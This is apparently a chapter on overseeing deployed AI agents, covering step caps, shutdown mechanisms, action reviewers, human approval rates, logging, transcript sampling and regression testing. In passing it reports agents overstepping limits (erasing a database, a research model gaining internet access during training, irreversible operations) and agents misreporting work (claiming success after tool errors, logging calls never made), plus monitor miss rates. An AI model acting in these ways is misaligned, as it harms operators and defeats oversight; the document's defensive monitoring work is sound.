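A scaffold can cap an agent's steps, running time and spending. The operator can base the step cap on past successful runs. If 99% of them finished within 40 steps, a cap of 40 loses about 1% of the successes and saves whatever longer runs would have spent after step 40. The scaffold should report a capped run as unfinished and list the actions the agent took. Otherwise someone may repeat an order that the agent placed just before the cap ended its run.

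Most deployed agents in 2025 worked under much tighter limits. In the survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. These figures come from 60 answers, probably skewed towards the researchers' professional networks. Current coding agents may make hundreds of calls in one turn. No practical limit on steps or time would have stopped the agent that erased a company's database in nine seconds.

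Operators also need a way to stop a run by hand. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the control system itself fails. According to 日本時事新聞, the stop acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function.

A fast shutdown mechanism helps only after someone decides to use it. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitors detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours.

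Stuck detectors stop an agent before it reaches its cap. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck after four consecutive steps with the same action and the same result. The rule doesn't use a model and takes almost no compute. But it would have missed Chen and colleagues' server-counting agent, which repeated its search only three times, and it misses an agent that alternates between two useless calls. It can also raise false alarms, for example when an agent checks on a slow job and correctly receives "still running" four times.

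Loops waste enough actions and tokens that a loop detector is worth using even if it raises some false alarms. In Chen and colleagues' tests with summarised histories, Qwen3-8B's looping runs took 10.5 more actions on average than its loop-free runs and used about 11,000 more tokens, though hard tasks may account for part of this difference. A detector can limit the waste, but blocking the repeated call doesn't stop the model from proposing it, so handing the stuck run to a person is often more useful.

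### Checks before an action takes effect

A program can detect some mistakes from the proposed action and the current state of the environment. Shan and colleagues built one that checks coding agents' assumptions. It takes a median of 1.5 milliseconds and uses no tokens, compared with 17.7 seconds for the best model judge they tested. When it warned an agent about a false assumption, the agent corrected the call 95% of the time in a controlled test and 97.8% of the time in live runs.

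The program can confirm that a file exists, but not that the agent should delete it. It also lets a call through when it can't verify an assumption, which is a sensible default for a coding agent whose mistakes mostly produce error messages. For a payment or a deletion, the operator may prefer to block the call until someone has checked the assumption.

For the coffee-filter agent, the scaffold could check each order against the supplier's list of compatible parts, the spending limit and the numbers of earlier requests. It should also fetch the price and stock again just before ordering, since the agent may have read them many steps earlier. These checks would stop the F-30 and the duplicate order, but the agent could still order an affordable filter that is compatible with the wrong machine.

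When a simple rule isn't enough, a second model can review the action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer for Codex. Codex does most of its work in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment, and needs approval for actions outside it. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

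The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by performing an irreversible operation. It does not judge actions inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

Real cases may be harder than artificial ones. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's comparable check missed 17% of real oversteps and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Cursor reports only interruptions. Its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. The figures come from different products and tests, so they don't show which check is best.

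### Human confirmation

People who approve actions all day seem to catch few of the dangerous ones. The software vendor Unless reports on an Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97% of requests. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked six that the check would have allowed.

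These figures are consistent if each tester encountered one dangerous command. In that case, the automated check caught 937, the testers caught 143, and the two together caught 943. Adding a person to the check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The paid testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own systems, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap between the check and the testers is too large to dismiss.

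Constant requests for permission can also lead people to weaken their own safeguards. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had given it standing permission to run a very broad class of commands.

It therefore makes sense to require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo. Darwin, another software vendor, cites Anthropic research in which only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 runs a day and ten actions per run would still have 800 requests to review, which would take more than 13 hours at a minute each. An agent that mainly places orders would produce far more requests.

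The approver also needs the right evidence. A request that reads "compatible filter, $22" presents the agent's guess as a fact. The scaffold should show the machine's model number from the register and the supplier's own description of the part, so the approver can see that an F-30 fits a K300.

People can also oversee an agent by watching a run and interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users give the agent more freedom but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. In the figures Darwin cites, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, though that person did not necessarily examine each action.

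### Keeping a complete log

A useful log records the model version, the prompt, each tool call and its arguments, the raw result, and the state of the environment before and after the run. It must also keep the summary that replaces older history at each compaction, because the agent then acts on that summary. Comparing the agent's transcript with the tools' own records reveals calls that appear in the transcript but were never made.

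Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI's Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* reports that OpenAI keeps Codex's logs as a complete audit trail. Such logs can be sensitive because a complete log would hold a second copy of any confidential data the agent retrieved. In the survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

Operators should also record how much work the agent did. Pan and colleagues point out that calculating an incident rate requires the number of runs, hours or tool calls as well as the number of incidents. If duplicate orders rise from five in March to ten in April while the total number of orders triples, the rate of duplicates per order has fallen by a third.

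### Choosing which transcripts to read

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs a day and fails in one of every 1,000, so ten runs fail each day. A reviewer who reads 200 random transcripts a day sees 2% of the runs. On average, the reviewer reads a failed one every five days, during which about 50 runs fail.

The wait also varies. The reviewer has a 36% chance of seeing no failures in five days, and needs about 15 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At five minutes per transcript, the reading takes nearly 17 hours a day, which is full-time work for two people. These estimates assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read, but a transcript can look harmless even when the run went wrong.

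Reviewers can find more failures in less time if a program first flags runs with warning signs, such as a repeated call, an order that the user later cancelled, or a tool error followed by a report of success. If the program flags six of the ten daily failures and 2% of the other runs, it flags about 206 runs a day. By reading 150 of these, reviewers would find more than four failures a day, about 22 times as many as by reading 200 runs at random.

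Reviewers should pick the other 50 transcripts at random from the unflagged runs. Those runs still include four failures a day, and reviewers will find one only about every seven weeks. But without this sample, they would have no direct way to learn what the flags miss.

The reviewers can't estimate the failure rate by dividing the failures they found by the 200 transcripts they read. That would give about 2.2%, when the true rate is 0.1%. They have to weight each group by its share of all runs:

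$$\hat r = \sum_g W_g\,\frac{f_g}{n_g}$$

Here $W_g$ is the share of runs in group $g$ (flagged or not), $n_g$ is the number of transcripts read from it, and $f_g$ is the number of failures among them.

Some teams interviewed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues already combine targeted and random sampling. A judge model rates its confidence in each response, and the teams send the low-confidence responses to experts and check a random share of the rest. How well this works depends on whether the judge is less confident when it is wrong.

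In the survey, 74% of the systems used human evaluation, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules, with some using several methods. Only 31 developers answered this question, so the 95% interval for human evaluation is roughly 57% to 86%.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a larger version of targeted review for the company's internal traffic. Automatic checks run first, then models investigate suspicious cases, and people respond to the serious ones. OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents to check whether the monitors would catch a known failure again. It also audits current traffic, which can reveal failures that nobody has recorded.

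### Turning incidents into tests

A failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (*FRACAS*) is a reliability engineering routine for recording each failure, finding its cause and checking the repair. Pan and colleagues recommend it for AI systems. For an agent, the last step should produce a *regression test*, which checks that an old failure has not returned.

An operator can build the test in two ways. The first is to save the context from just before the mistake and ask the new version for its next action. This tests the decision that went wrong, but the saved context contains the old version's thoughts, which the new version might never have written. The second is to rebuild the environment and run the whole task again. This shows whether the new version fails by another route, but it takes more work and computation and may not recreate the original conditions. OpenAI notes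 that its replays did not always lead to the same unwanted action.

One clean replay is weak evidence that a fix worked. If the old version fails in 20% of replays, it would still pass a single replay 80% of the time. It would pass 14 in a row only about 4% of the time, so 14 clean replays are reasonable evidence that something has improved.

The test also needs a matching case in which the agent should act. After the F-30 incident, the operator could test one catalogue without a suitable filter and another that contains the F-20. An agent that now asks for help every time would pass the first test and fail the second. Changing the machine and part numbers can reveal a fix that works only for the K200.

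In 15 of the 20 case studies by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, the team had no fixed set of tasks with expected results to which such tests could be added. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. The other five teams built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

Feedback from live use can arrive too late to prevent harm. One team's agent helped clinicians get approval from insurers, and the team learned of its mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. If such a team saved cases, it could test a new model on them within hours.

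The test collection needs upkeep, because a test built on a supplier's catalogue format may fail after the supplier changes the format, even if the agent works correctly. The collection also covers only known failures. For example, the defences described in *When Errors Become Narratives* stopped most repeat incidents but no new ones.

### Reporting duties

A few companies must also report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It defines frontier models as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours.

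OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly in response to the California law. The framework's risk assessments draw on monitoring after release and on investigations of serious incidents. The company's own policy covers more than critical incidents. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and that any employee can propose an incident for publication.

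Neither state law requires an office that runs an ordering agent on another company's model to report a wrong order.
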